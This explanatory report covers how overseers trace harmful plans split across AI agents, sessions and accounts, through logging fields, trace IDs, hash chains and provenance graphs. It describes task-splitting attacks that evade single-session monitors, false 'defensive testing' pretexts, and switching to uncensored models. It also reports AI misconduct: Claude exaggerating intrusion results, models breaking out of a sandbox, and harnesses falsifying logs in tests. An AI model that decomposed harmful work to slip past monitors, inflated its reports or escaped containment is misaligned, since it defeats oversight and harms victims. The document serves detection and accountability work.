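# Tracing a Harmful Plan Split Across Many AI Agents and Accounts

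## What it means to split a plan across agents, and what overseers try to trace

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search the web, run code or send email as well as answer questions. People can start many agents at once and give each a small job. A plan that would once have appeared in one long conversation can then be spread over dozens of separate records. This makes a harmful plan hard to notice, because most automatic safety checks cover one conversation at a time. A conversation in which an agent tidies the layout of an invoice looks like office work, which it nearly always is.

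An *overseer* has to piece the plan back together. Overseers are anyone who must detect or investigate harmful agent activity, such as the company that hosts the model, a business that deploys agents, a regulator, or a police force.

### An invented fraud in six sessions

Suppose a man wants to trick a wholesaler into paying a supplier's invoice into his own bank account. He has a commercial AI agent do the paperwork, split across three accounts into tasks that honest firms also request. Under the first account, one session gathers public information about the wholesaler's suppliers and another drafts a polite letter about a change of bank details. Under the second, three sessions lay out an invoice, translate some correspondence and answer a clerk's query. Under the third, a single session sets up a spreadsheet of incoming payments, and its agent hands the currency conversions to a helper.

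An *agent instance* is one running copy of the agent, with its own context (the text the model works from). A *session* is one continuous run or conversation, and the software normally clears the context when the session ends. A *sub-agent* is an instance that another agent starts to do part of its task. The helper is a sub-agent, so the fraud takes six sessions and at least seven instances. An *account* is the registration under which a customer sends requests and receives bills. The *vendor* hosts the model and logs the calls to it, and the *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds its account. The man is one operator with three accounts, so the vendor sees him as three customers unless it looks further.

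His scheme is a *distributed plan* because its steps run in separate instances, sessions or accounts. A *campaign* is a set of actions that an overseer has concluded served one plan. The campaign may not match the actual plan. For example, an overseer might find only five of the six sessions and wrongly include one from an honest bookkeeper with a similar spreadsheet.

The arrangement works because the man remembers earlier sessions and the agent doesn't, as Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet*, a proposal for detecting misuse across sessions. He carries the letter and the invoice from one session to the next in his own files, so only he has the finished kit. Some agents do keep notes between sessions, and those notes would give an overseer a record to follow. Isak and Dressman leave memory systems out of their study because sessions with a shared memory are no longer independent.

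### Three questions

An investigator who starts from the invoice session needs to find out which other actions belong to the same plan, which account or operator is behind them, and who is responsible for the harm. In an easy case the same evidence answers all three questions, which is probably why people treat them as one. Vendors separate at least the first two. *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, investigates misuse, lists detecting, investigating and attributing as separate steps, and says investigators work out who is behind an activity "where the evidence allows".

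An account is a poor stand-in for a plan, because unrelated people can share one account and a single operation can use many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had produced the application in about an hour. An overseer who treated all the account's activity as one campaign would have wrongly linked these customers. The report also describes how the Chinese company Alibaba reached Claude through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, then moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other companies,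 DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Correctly linking a campaign's sessions also doesn't reveal who ran it. Customers' software identifies itself to a vendor with an API key, a secret string that works like a password, and thieves collect these keys. Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and that this traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. If the third account in the invented fraud belonged to a florist whose key had leaked, an overseer could link all six sessions correctly but wrongly trace the fraud to the florist.

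Files on a seized computer can mislead in the same way. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a survey of what coding agents leave on the machines they run on, found login files that may contain account identifiers and access tokens, which could help identify the operator. But Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a case in which the attacker had copied onto a machine a Claude agent that previously belonged to a software developer. Any old identifiers among its files would have pointed to the developer rather than the attacker.

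Finding the operator also does not settle who is responsible. Anthropic traced a network of roughly 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency whose political line changed depending on who was paying, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines a national identity system for agents in China, describes a worse threat, in which an instigator uses payment, coercion or identity theft to have a real person registered as the agent's principal. Lawful tracing then works as designed but leads to someone who did not instigate the harm, or who has no money to compensate the victim.

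The operator may also have meant no harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes deployments meant to cause harm from legitimate tasks that go wrong, and the trace from victim to operator could look identical in both cases. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) define "thin" identification as tying an agent's actions to a human. They consider it a necessary first step where a human ought to be liable, but they say explicitly that the law may hold no human liable.

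### Four degrees of separation

How much of the plan an overseer can recover depends on how far apart its pieces are and whose computers they are on. A *correlator* is a recorded attribute that can link records, such as an account number or a payment card. Correlators become scarcer as you go down this table.

| Degree of separation | What may still join the pieces | Records that survive | Who holds them |
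|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents under one orchestrator (the agent or program that hands out the work) | A common parent, usually a common account | The instructions to each sub-agent and the results it returned; session logs on the machine that ran them | The vendor, for whatever ran on its model; the operator |
| Sessions under one account | The account number | Prompts, outputs and tool calls of each session, filed under one user | The vendor; often the operator, in local logs |
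| Accounts with one hidden owner | Payment details, network addresses, similar content | The same session records under several names, with sign-up, billing and connection data | The vendor |
| Several vendors, or self-hosted models (run on the operator's own hardware) | Infrastructure or content that turns up in more than one place | A fragment at each vendor; for a self-hosted model, only what the operator's machine happens to keep; traces on the systems the agents contacted | Each vendor for its own part; the operator; victims and online services |

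An overseer may not have all of these records. Some customers buy a zero-data-retention service, in which the vendor does not keep the content of their requests, and Anthropic found a research platform using such a service to hide what its users were asking. For those requests, even the second row contains little more than the fact that someone called the model.

Sub-agents under one orchestrator are the easy case if the vendor hosts the orchestrator, but it doesn't have to. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a test system whose orchestrator ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, and gave narrow jobs to sub-agents on gpt-5.2, a commercial model. The monitor had access only to the sub-agents, not to the one context that contained the whole objective. It caught this arrangement about a fifth as often as earlier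 kinds of attack. An attack can therefore belong in both the first and last rows of the table, and the last row determines what the vendor knows.

The second and third rows differ in one assumption. Isak and Dressman join sessions by user ID and state that they assume an attacker who stays within one account. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can open as many accounts as needed, so they have to look for similarities in what the accounts do.

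The fraud that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001 is an example of the last row. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI personas advertised as human. Claude wrote the personas' messages, roughly 2.36 million in two weeks of April 2026. A small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps convincing, and an image-editing model made the portraits. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio charged for it. Anthropic banned the accounts, including what it calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations", and sent its findings to the other vendors, who would otherwise have seen only an unremarkable service in their own logs.

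### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

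Human operators chose the targets. A framework built around Claude Code broke each attack into technical tasks and gave them to Claude sub-agents. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people approved steps such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. The software around the model tracked each attack's progress and gathered results across sessions.

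Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, after which investigators spent ten days mapping its extent and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues summarise this as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions", which seems a fair reading of a ten-day search through many accounts. But Anthropic does not explain in its report how investigators matched one session or account with another, which is what another overseer would most want to know. It also doesn't set out its evidence for the state sponsor. The case is good evidence that a vendor can reassemble a divided attack, but it doesn't show how often such a reassembly goes wrong or how many attacks a vendor never reassembles.

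At its peak the framework made thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic used that rate as evidence that software rather than a person was driving the model. A slower operator would have left less of this evidence. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a discovery. An investigator who accepted the transcripts as accurate would have counted break-ins that never happened.

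Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If some steps ran on other models, they are missing from its account.

### Logs that attackers left on their own machines

Researchers at Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, studied logs kept by operators' coding agents. Agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini record prompts on the computer where they run. For Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026, the researchers collected logs that people had exposed online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

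Splitting risky work over several sessions and files was one of the methods that got past the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, overstates the method's place in the study. Talos found that most of the time, the actors said they had permission and the model went along. Talos doesn't report how many actors split their work, and its logs could not provide a reliable count because they came from careless people.

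Its clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, an attack toolkit with more than a dozen agents in separate roles and 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage of an operation. No agent had the full objective. Talos attributes a series of intrusions, mostly in Southeast Asia, to the toolkit's users, and saw little or no sign of a model refusing. Its researchers could read in the playbooks how the work was divided, but a vendor that received the same requests one at a time would have had to infer it.

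Another actor, a Spanish speaker, wanted an agent to find weaknesses in an app on Telegram. When the model resisted, the actor switched to an uncensored one and continued with considerable success. The first vendor's log, on its own, would presumably show an attempt that the safeguards had stopped.

Even a full set of logs can leave the first question unanswered. One Turkish-speaking actor ran cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines, 582 at the peak, and used AI throughout the server environment behind it. Although the person and the server environment were the same, Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly connected the AI to making or spreading the mining tools, and it does not claim a connection. On the second question, Talos says the language is strong evidence of a Turkish speaker, but it has lower confidence that the operator is based in Türkiye, because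 language cannot establish nationality or location. As for responsibility, Talos often could not tell whether someone probing a website was working for a client or had made the client up to persuade the model.

### Plans that nobody divided

In the hypothetical fraud, a man divides the work himself, while in the espionage case a framework divided the work on targets that people had picked. The two cases are much alike for an overseer because in both, a human wants the result and an instruction somewhere states it.

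Agents' actions can also add up to harm that nobody asked for. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist. The remaining systems report that they kept within the householder's instructions, and no one can say where the agent that authorised the connection came from. The case is fictional, but it is closer than the fraud to the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, in which models under a sanctioned test broke out of their sandbox.

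The evidence an overseer should expect depends on whether the plan was split deliberately. Someone who splits a plan to avoid notice has good reason to spoil the correlators by using fresh accounts or stolen keys. Agents that stumble into harm while doing a permitted job may well have left the account numbers intact, and the operator may be the first to call for help. In that case the second question is easy to answer, but the first is harder, because the logs may contain no statement of the plan, only a series of steps that each made sense to the agent taking it.

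## Deciding what to log

An overseer can only link records that exist, and whoever set up the logging chose what to keep before anyone suspected a plan. When an agent sends an email, the log might record only the time and the words "email sent", which lets an investigator do little more than count emails. A fuller entry would also record the recipient, the session, the agent that assigned the job and the permission the sender acted under.

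### A minimum event record

An *event* is one step an agent takes, such as calling a tool, starting a sub-agent or changing a stored file. The ten fields below are roughly the minimum an overseer needs for each event.

| Field | Link it permits | What an overseer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Puts events from different logs in order | Any way to tell which of two agents acted first |
| Account | Joins the sessions of one customer | The cheapest link between sessions |
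| Session | Joins the steps of one run | The boundary between unrelated jobs under one account |
| Instance | Separates agents that worked side by side | Which copy of the agent took the step |
| Parent instance | Joins a sub-agent to the agent that started it | The structure of the job, since sub-agents then look independent |
| Model version | Joins an action to the exact model behind it | The chance to rerun the step on the same model |
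| Tool call and arguments | Joins the action to a recipient, address or file, and so to a victim's own log | The target of the action |
| Result | Joins one step's output to the next step's input | The difference between an attempt and a success |
| Memory reads and writes | Joins sessions that used the same file or note | Links that survive when the software clears an agent's context |
| Authority | Joins the action to the person or policy that allowed it | The difference between a permitted job and one nobody approved |

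In the invented invoice fraud, these fields would sort the six sessions into three groups by account and link the currency helper to the agent that started it. They would not link the groups to each other, because the man moved the letter and the invoice between accounts himself.

It is easy to log an action but leave out its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working draft on agent identity with seven minimum audit fields. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these fields include the action an agent requested but omit values such as the recipient. With only those fields, an investigator with a complaint from one recipient could not find the matching entry. An early version of the draft (IETF, 2026) calls for a unique, stable agent identifier, but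 one identifier may cover many running copies of the same agent, so the log also needs a separate instance number.

The authority field should point to evidence of approval that an investigator can check outside the agent's log. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log identifies a permission from the firm's authorization server that a user had approved for that recipient and that exact file. For another, the log contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server never issued a permission. Both emails look approved, but an investigator can verify only the first approval elsewhere. The field should also include credentials that bind an agent to its owner, which matter most when an account is new.

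*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs the tool call a model proposed separately from what the software then ran, so that a blocked attempt isn't mistaken for an action. It leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may fall under a provider's ban on logging it. This omission makes it harder to judge what an agent was doing, and a vendor that already holds the reasoning might choose to log it.

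Their tests on synthetic agent workloads also give a reason to log named fields instead of running text. A structured query for delegations returned only relevant events, while about one in 13 text search results was relevant. For decisions by guardrails (automatic checks on an agent's actions), about one in 77 text search results was relevant.

### Passing an identifier from agent to agent

A vendor can attach account and session numbers to everything it receives, but linking a parent agent to its sub-agents requires an identifier that is passed along with the work. Engineers already had such an identifier for websites, where a single click may trigger requests to dozens of services. They call all the work done for one request a *trace* and each piece of it a *span*.

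W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), a candidate version of what became a web standard the following year, defines a header named `traceparent` that one program sends to the next (W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium). A header looks like this:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

After the two-digit version number come 32 characters that identify the whole trace, then 16 that identify the sender's current span. The final two digits hold flags, one of which signals that the sender may have recorded its own side. The header passes from orchestrator to tool as follows:

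1. The orchestrator receives a job, and its tracing software generates a trace ID.
2. To hand work to a sub-agent, the orchestrator opens a span for that call and sends the trace ID and the span's ID in the header.
3. The sub-agent's software keeps the trace ID and records the orchestrator's span as the parent of its own work.
4. To call a tool, the sub-agent opens a new span and sends a header with the same trace ID and the new span's ID.
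5. The tool's server logs its work under the same trace ID, with the sub-agent's span as the parent.

An investigator who later collects all three logs can select everything with one trace ID and rebuild the tree from the parent IDs.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such calls. A finished MCP proposal reserves a place for `traceparent` in each message's metadata, but the software still has to use it. MCP's *Server Context*, the documentation for the Ruby version, explains that the library passes the value through untouched but leaves developers to connect it to their tracing software. If a developer forgets, the tool's log has no trace ID.

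The header carries only identifiers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting records of what software does, is developing a shared vocabulary for describing the work itself. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes between creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. It also provides names for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. The two model names can differ because a request may give a general name such as `gpt-4` and the reply a dated version.

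An overseer can't assume that software following these conventions logs everything they name. Logging prompts and replies is opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* asks for a conversation ID where the software has one readily available, but leaves it optional for developers who manage the conversation history themselves. The conventions are also unfinished, with no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

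Meanwhile, developers are devising their own logging methods. Since July 2026, Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, has recorded each agent run, the run that called it and the conversation. But according to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, these are stored in a free-form list of tags, so a reader has to recognise them by their prefixes.

Sampling can make these logs nearly useless to an overseer. Recording every request is expensive, so companies that trace for performance often keep a random share, which is enough to find slow requests. W3C gives one trace in 100 as an example. Suppose each of the fraud's six sessions were a separate trace, sampled independently at that rate. The chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent. An overseer needs at least two to have anything to join, and the chance of keeping two or more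 is about 0.15 percent.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose an orchestrator asks one agent to research suppliers and another to check their credit. The table shortens each ID to four characters.

| Event | Trace ID | Own ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator starts the job | 0af7 | 51d0 | none |
| Orchestrator invokes the research agent | 0af7 | b7ad | 51d0 |
| Research agent writes `suppliers.csv` | 0af7 | 00f0 | b7ad |
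| Orchestrator invokes the credit agent | 0af7 | c3e8 | 51d0 |
| Credit agent queries another company's service | 0af7 | 9e47 | c3e8 |
| That service looks up the supplier | d815 | 6b02 | none |
| Two days later, a mail agent reads `suppliers.csv` | 72bc | 1f9a | none |

The rows under 0af7 form a complete tree. The last two rows continue the same work, but a search for 0af7 would miss both.

The mail agent ran in a new session, and its software received no request that could supply a trace ID. If the same customer ran both sessions, their logs have the same account number, but so do the logs of everything else that customer did that week. The file links the two sessions more specifically, but it has no `traceparent` header to carry a trace ID.

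*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *context fracture* for cases where the history that would explain an action is scattered across tools, sessions and agent instances. Files, tickets and databases carry information between them unnoticed. A monitor that checks only the mail agent detects a routine message with an attachment and has no record of who wrote the file or why.

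One proposal is for the file store to tag each write with the session, the user's request and the agent's role. The monitor would see the tag when an agent later read that data, and could flag an action that combines material from requests that don't fit together. The proposal has no calibrated version yet, so nobody knows how much storage the tags would need or how often the monitor would flag ordinary office work.

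Overseers can make a cruder link with existing technology. If the log records a fingerprint of the file at every write and read, they can match the research agent's write to the mail agent's read. An edit in between changes the fingerprint, so the log must also include the file's path and any intermediate writes. The W3C has a standard vocabulary, PROV, for turning such records into a graph.

The break at the credit service has a different cause. Another company can discard an incoming header and start its own trace, and W3C tells software to do so when it can't read the header's version. Even if the service keeps the ID, its log stays with the other company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), written for agents that work across company boundaries, calls this a "broken attribution chain" and proposes that organisations sign their log segments and join them through a shared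 identity system. Without such a system, the caller can at least log any reference number the service returns and ask the other company about it later.

An unbroken trace also doesn't show who gave permission. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, one grant of authority can lead to several traces, and one trace can contain work done under several grants. The design therefore gives each event a delegation ID and a parent delegation ID beside the trace fields. Because headers pass through other people's systems, it keeps sensitive data out of them and sends only identifiers that point to protected records. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, makes a similar proposal that would extend Trace Context with identity, delegation and the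 current state of authorization.

### Making later changes visible

Someone who wants to hide a step may edit the log afterwards. The usual protection is a *hash chain*. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to change the data and keep the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, computes each log entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, a sequence number and the entry's contents.

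In a toy hash chain, each log entry has a number that stands for its contents. To get the entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 17, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Contents number | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator starts the research agent | 412 | 0 | 0 × 17 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. Research agent writes the file | 305 | 412 | 412 × 17 + 305 = 7,309 | 309 |
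| 3. Mail agent reads the file | 288 | 309 | 309 × 17 + 288 = 5,541 | 541 |

Now suppose someone alters entry 2, changing its contents number to 306. Its hash becomes 310, but entry 3 still lists 309 as the previous hash, so a check fails there. To cover this up, the person must also recompute entry 3, which gives 310 × 17 + 288 = 5,558 and a final hash of 558. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who knows that the last hash was 541 can detect the change.

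So a party outside the log owner's control has to keep that last hash, a step called *anchoring*. aiAuthZ lets an operator fetch the latest hash and store it in an outside system that allows no edits. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one hash for each batch of events on a public blockchain. With 100 events per batch, this cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. *NovaFabric* (2026), another logging system for agents, traces the basic idea to Haber and Stornetta's much earlier work on time-stamping documents.

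Anchoring protects only past entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an attacker controls the machine, their recorder can't guarantee that new entries are true. They also say it can't guarantee that every event reaches the log.

### Why an agent must not keep its own log

A model's *harness*, the code that runs its tools, usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed verification every time because the harness falsified each entry before computing its hash.

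Records can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs in one set, though the records looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

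Careful reading is a poor substitute for logging. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a panel of people noticed 37 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the clean records. The best model noticed about half of the alterations.

Adding a *second writer* did work. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded both in a ledger kept outside the harness. They then compared the ledger with the log, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the log as inventions. Under rules fixed before the test records existed, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used small coding tasks in a sandbox where nothing could bypass the ledger, but an agent on a real machine may have ways around it.

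Zhao proves that signing an agent's log cannot replace having a second writer. An agent that takes a forbidden action and leaves it out can produce the same log as one that complied. Any check based only on that log must give the same result in both cases, so it can never safely establish that the agent complied. Moving the log to another of the operator's servers helps against a rogue agent, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a reader still has to trust the operator.

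The operator may be the suspect in a distributed plan. The model provider is then the obvious party to keep a second record, since every call to its model passes through its servers. In one set of runs, the provider's stored copy of each call matched Dai and colleagues' ledger byte for byte. For actions that don't involve the model, the second record has to come from whatever carries them out, such as a mail gateway or a bank.

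### Full text, metadata or hashes

A log can keep the full text of every step, only the surrounding details (*metadata*), or metadata plus a hash of the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for metadata with hashes, so a million sessions with 50 events each would take 25.6 gigabytes. Leaving out one 32-byte hash per event would save 1.6 gigabytes. If each event adds 20 kilobytes of new text, storing that text would take a terabyte.

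Full text can take far more storage if the logging is careless. An agent normally sends the model its whole conversation so far with every call. If the log saves every request in full, a 50-step session stores the first step 50 times, the second 49 times, and so on, for a total of 1,275 pieces of text instead of 50. The million sessions then take 25.5 terabytes.

| What the log keeps | Storage for a million sessions | Privacy | What an investigator can find out |
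|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 terabyte, or 25.5 with repeats | Exposes customers' documents, personal data and passwords | What the agent did, what the user asked for, and whether two sessions worked on similar material |
| Metadata only | 24 gigabytes | Reveals habits and contacts, but no text | Who called which tool and when, and which agent started which |
| Metadata and hashes | 25.6 gigabytes | Hides long texts, but short values are open to guessing | All of the above, plus whether two sessions handled an identical file |

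In this report, metadata includes tool names but not the arguments passed to the tools. Arguments are grouped with the conversation text because they often contain names and addresses. An operator who wants the minimum record without storing the full conversation could keep the arguments and drop the rest of the text.

If a vendor logs a hash of each file a session produces, it can take a fraudulent invoice from a victim and search for the session that produced that exact file. The search finds nothing if the fraudster changed one character. Hashes also give poor protection to short values such as phone numbers, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match. Methods for comparing records between companies without revealing them have to deal with this weakness too.

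Encryption avoids some of the trade-off, though it saves no space. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's text with its own key, so an operator can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor and leave the rest closed. If a court compels the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, it can read every event in that batch. In aiAuthZ, a clean-up process erases encrypted text after a set period, and the hash chain can still be verified because the entries' hashes do not cover the encrypted text itself.

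### What the law requires and how long records last

The main European rules on AI logs don't apply yet. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider of such a system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the business that deploys it. Each must keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

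These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Zhao, they start on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

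Even then, the rules will cover only part of the problem. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and an ordinary office assistant that someone uses for invoice fraud probably won't qualify. Zhao observes that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them. A system could comply without logging parent instances. Other laws may already apply in some industries. Kuehlewind and Birkholz cite the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive as rules that require firms to be able to trace and audit transactions.

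Most investigations, then, are limited by how long the vendor chooses or agrees to keep its records. If a vendor deletes prompts and replies after 30 days, it may lose much of the evidence before anyone reports a crime. The man in the invented fraud researches suppliers on day 1, drafts the letter on day 10 and makes the invoice on day 50, and the wholesaler notices its money is missing on day 75. By then the vendor has text only from day 45 onwards, so it can read the invoice session but has at best billing and connection data for the earlier ones. If it kept metadata and hashes longer than text, it could see that those sessions existed and compare their hashes with those of the victim's files. An overseer who suspects an account early can also copy its records before they are deleted.

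Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor does not keep the text of a session, and whether it may keep hashes depends on the contract's wording. The operator's own log may then be the only full record of the session. If the operator is the suspect, an investigator has to check that log against records from the mail gateways, banks and websites the agent contacted. There is no second record of steps that never left the operator's machine.

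## Building a provenance graph and tracing an outcome back

Once the logs are in one place, an overseer still has to connect the events in them to learn how an email or a payment came about. This is usually done with a *provenance graph*, a record of which actors and activities used or produced which data. Trace identifiers already connect the events of one job, but a provenance graph can also connect jobs that have only a file in common.

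### The PROV vocabulary

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the standard vocabulary for these graphs, which have three types of node. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an email. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV agents include people, organisations and software.

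Because an entity has "fixed aspects", the old and new versions of an overwritten file can be separate entities, and an investigator can ask which version a later activity read.

Five relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(activity, entity)` | The activity began to use the entity |
| `wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity)` | The activity finished producing the entity |
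| `wasDerivedFrom(new, old)` | Someone or something transformed or updated the old entity, or built on it, to make the new one |
| `wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent)` | The agent had some responsibility for the activity |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(delegate, principal)` | The delegate acted for the principal, who keeps some responsibility |

The relations between data and activities point from the later to the earlier, so an investigator who follows them moves back in time.

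### A trace by hand

In the earlier tracing example, a research agent wrote `suppliers.csv`, and a mail agent read it two days later in a new session. Suppose the mail agent drafts a letter from the file, and a third agent, in a third session, emails the letter to the accounts office. The office pays the supplier at the account number in the letter, which turns out to belong to a thief. The logs yield these records:

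| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 10:00 | `used(research, web-page)` |
| 1 March, 10:05 | `wasGeneratedBy(suppliers-v1, research)` |
| 3 March, 09:00 | `used(draft, suppliers-v1)` |
| 3 March, 09:01 | `used(draft, style-guide)` |
| 3 March, 09:04 | `wasGeneratedBy(letter, draft)` |
| 3 March, 14:00 | `used(send, letter)` |
| 3 March, 14:01 | `wasGeneratedBy(email, send)` |
| 4 March, 11:00 | `wasGeneratedBy(suppliers-v2, research-update)` |

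Other records associate `research`, `draft` and `send` with the three AI agents, and state that each agent acted on behalf of account 17. The investigator starts from the email:

1. The activity `send` generated `email`, and the only entity it had used was `letter`.
2. The activity `draft` generated `letter`. By then it had used both `suppliers-v1` and `style-guide`, so the investigator follows both.
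3. No record shows where `style-guide` came from, and that branch ends.
4. The activity `research` generated `suppliers-v1` after using `web-page`, which came from outside the firm. The trace ends there.

The later version of the supplier file cannot be part of the path because it did not exist when the mail agent read the file. The remaining path runs through three sessions to a web page, and the delegation records link all three agents to account 17.

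So far the investigator knows only what *could* have influenced the letter. W3C warns that using one thing while making another doesn't prove derivation, and gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. PROV doesn't specify a test for derivation, so the investigator must choose one. Searching for the account number is enough here. If the number appears in the web page, the supplier file and the letter but not in the style guide, the investigator has good grounds to add `wasDerivedFrom(letter, suppliers-v1)`.

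### Adding prompts and model calls

The mail agent must have called its model at least once to write the letter, but the graph shows this work as a single node, `draft`. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV so that a graph can include such calls. It makes AI agents a class of PROV agent and treats each tool execution and each model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model, and the graph records the model's name, provider and settings. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. PROV's `wasInformedBy` relation links a tool execution to the model calls it relied on. With these records, an investigator in the supplier case who reached `draft` could open the prompt and check whether it contained the account number.

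The demonstration concerns a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. An agent using GPT-4o chooses how to print each layer. Each decision feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect many later decisions. If a decision about layer 2 looks wrong, a query traces it back through the tool execution and the model call to the prompt and response. Another query traces forward to the decisions that the mistake may have affected.

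Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live link from its sensors was still in development. They show that the graph can answer these questions, but they do not measure how often the answers are right. Their software also requires developers to mark each tool and send model calls through a wrapper. Any call that bypasses the wrapper is missing from the graph, which is a serious limitation if the developer is the suspect.

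### What PROV cannot express

Even with the prompts included, the graph doesn't show whether the web page was a good reason to believe the account number, because PROV's relations describe how data came about and don't compare the content of two pieces of data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, defines nine relations. Three of them (use, generation and derivation) come unchanged from PROV. The other six appear below, with examples from the supplier case.

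| Relation | Closest PROV relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | None | A bank's confirmation gives grounds to believe that the account is the supplier's |
| Contradict | None | The supplier's contract lists a different account number |
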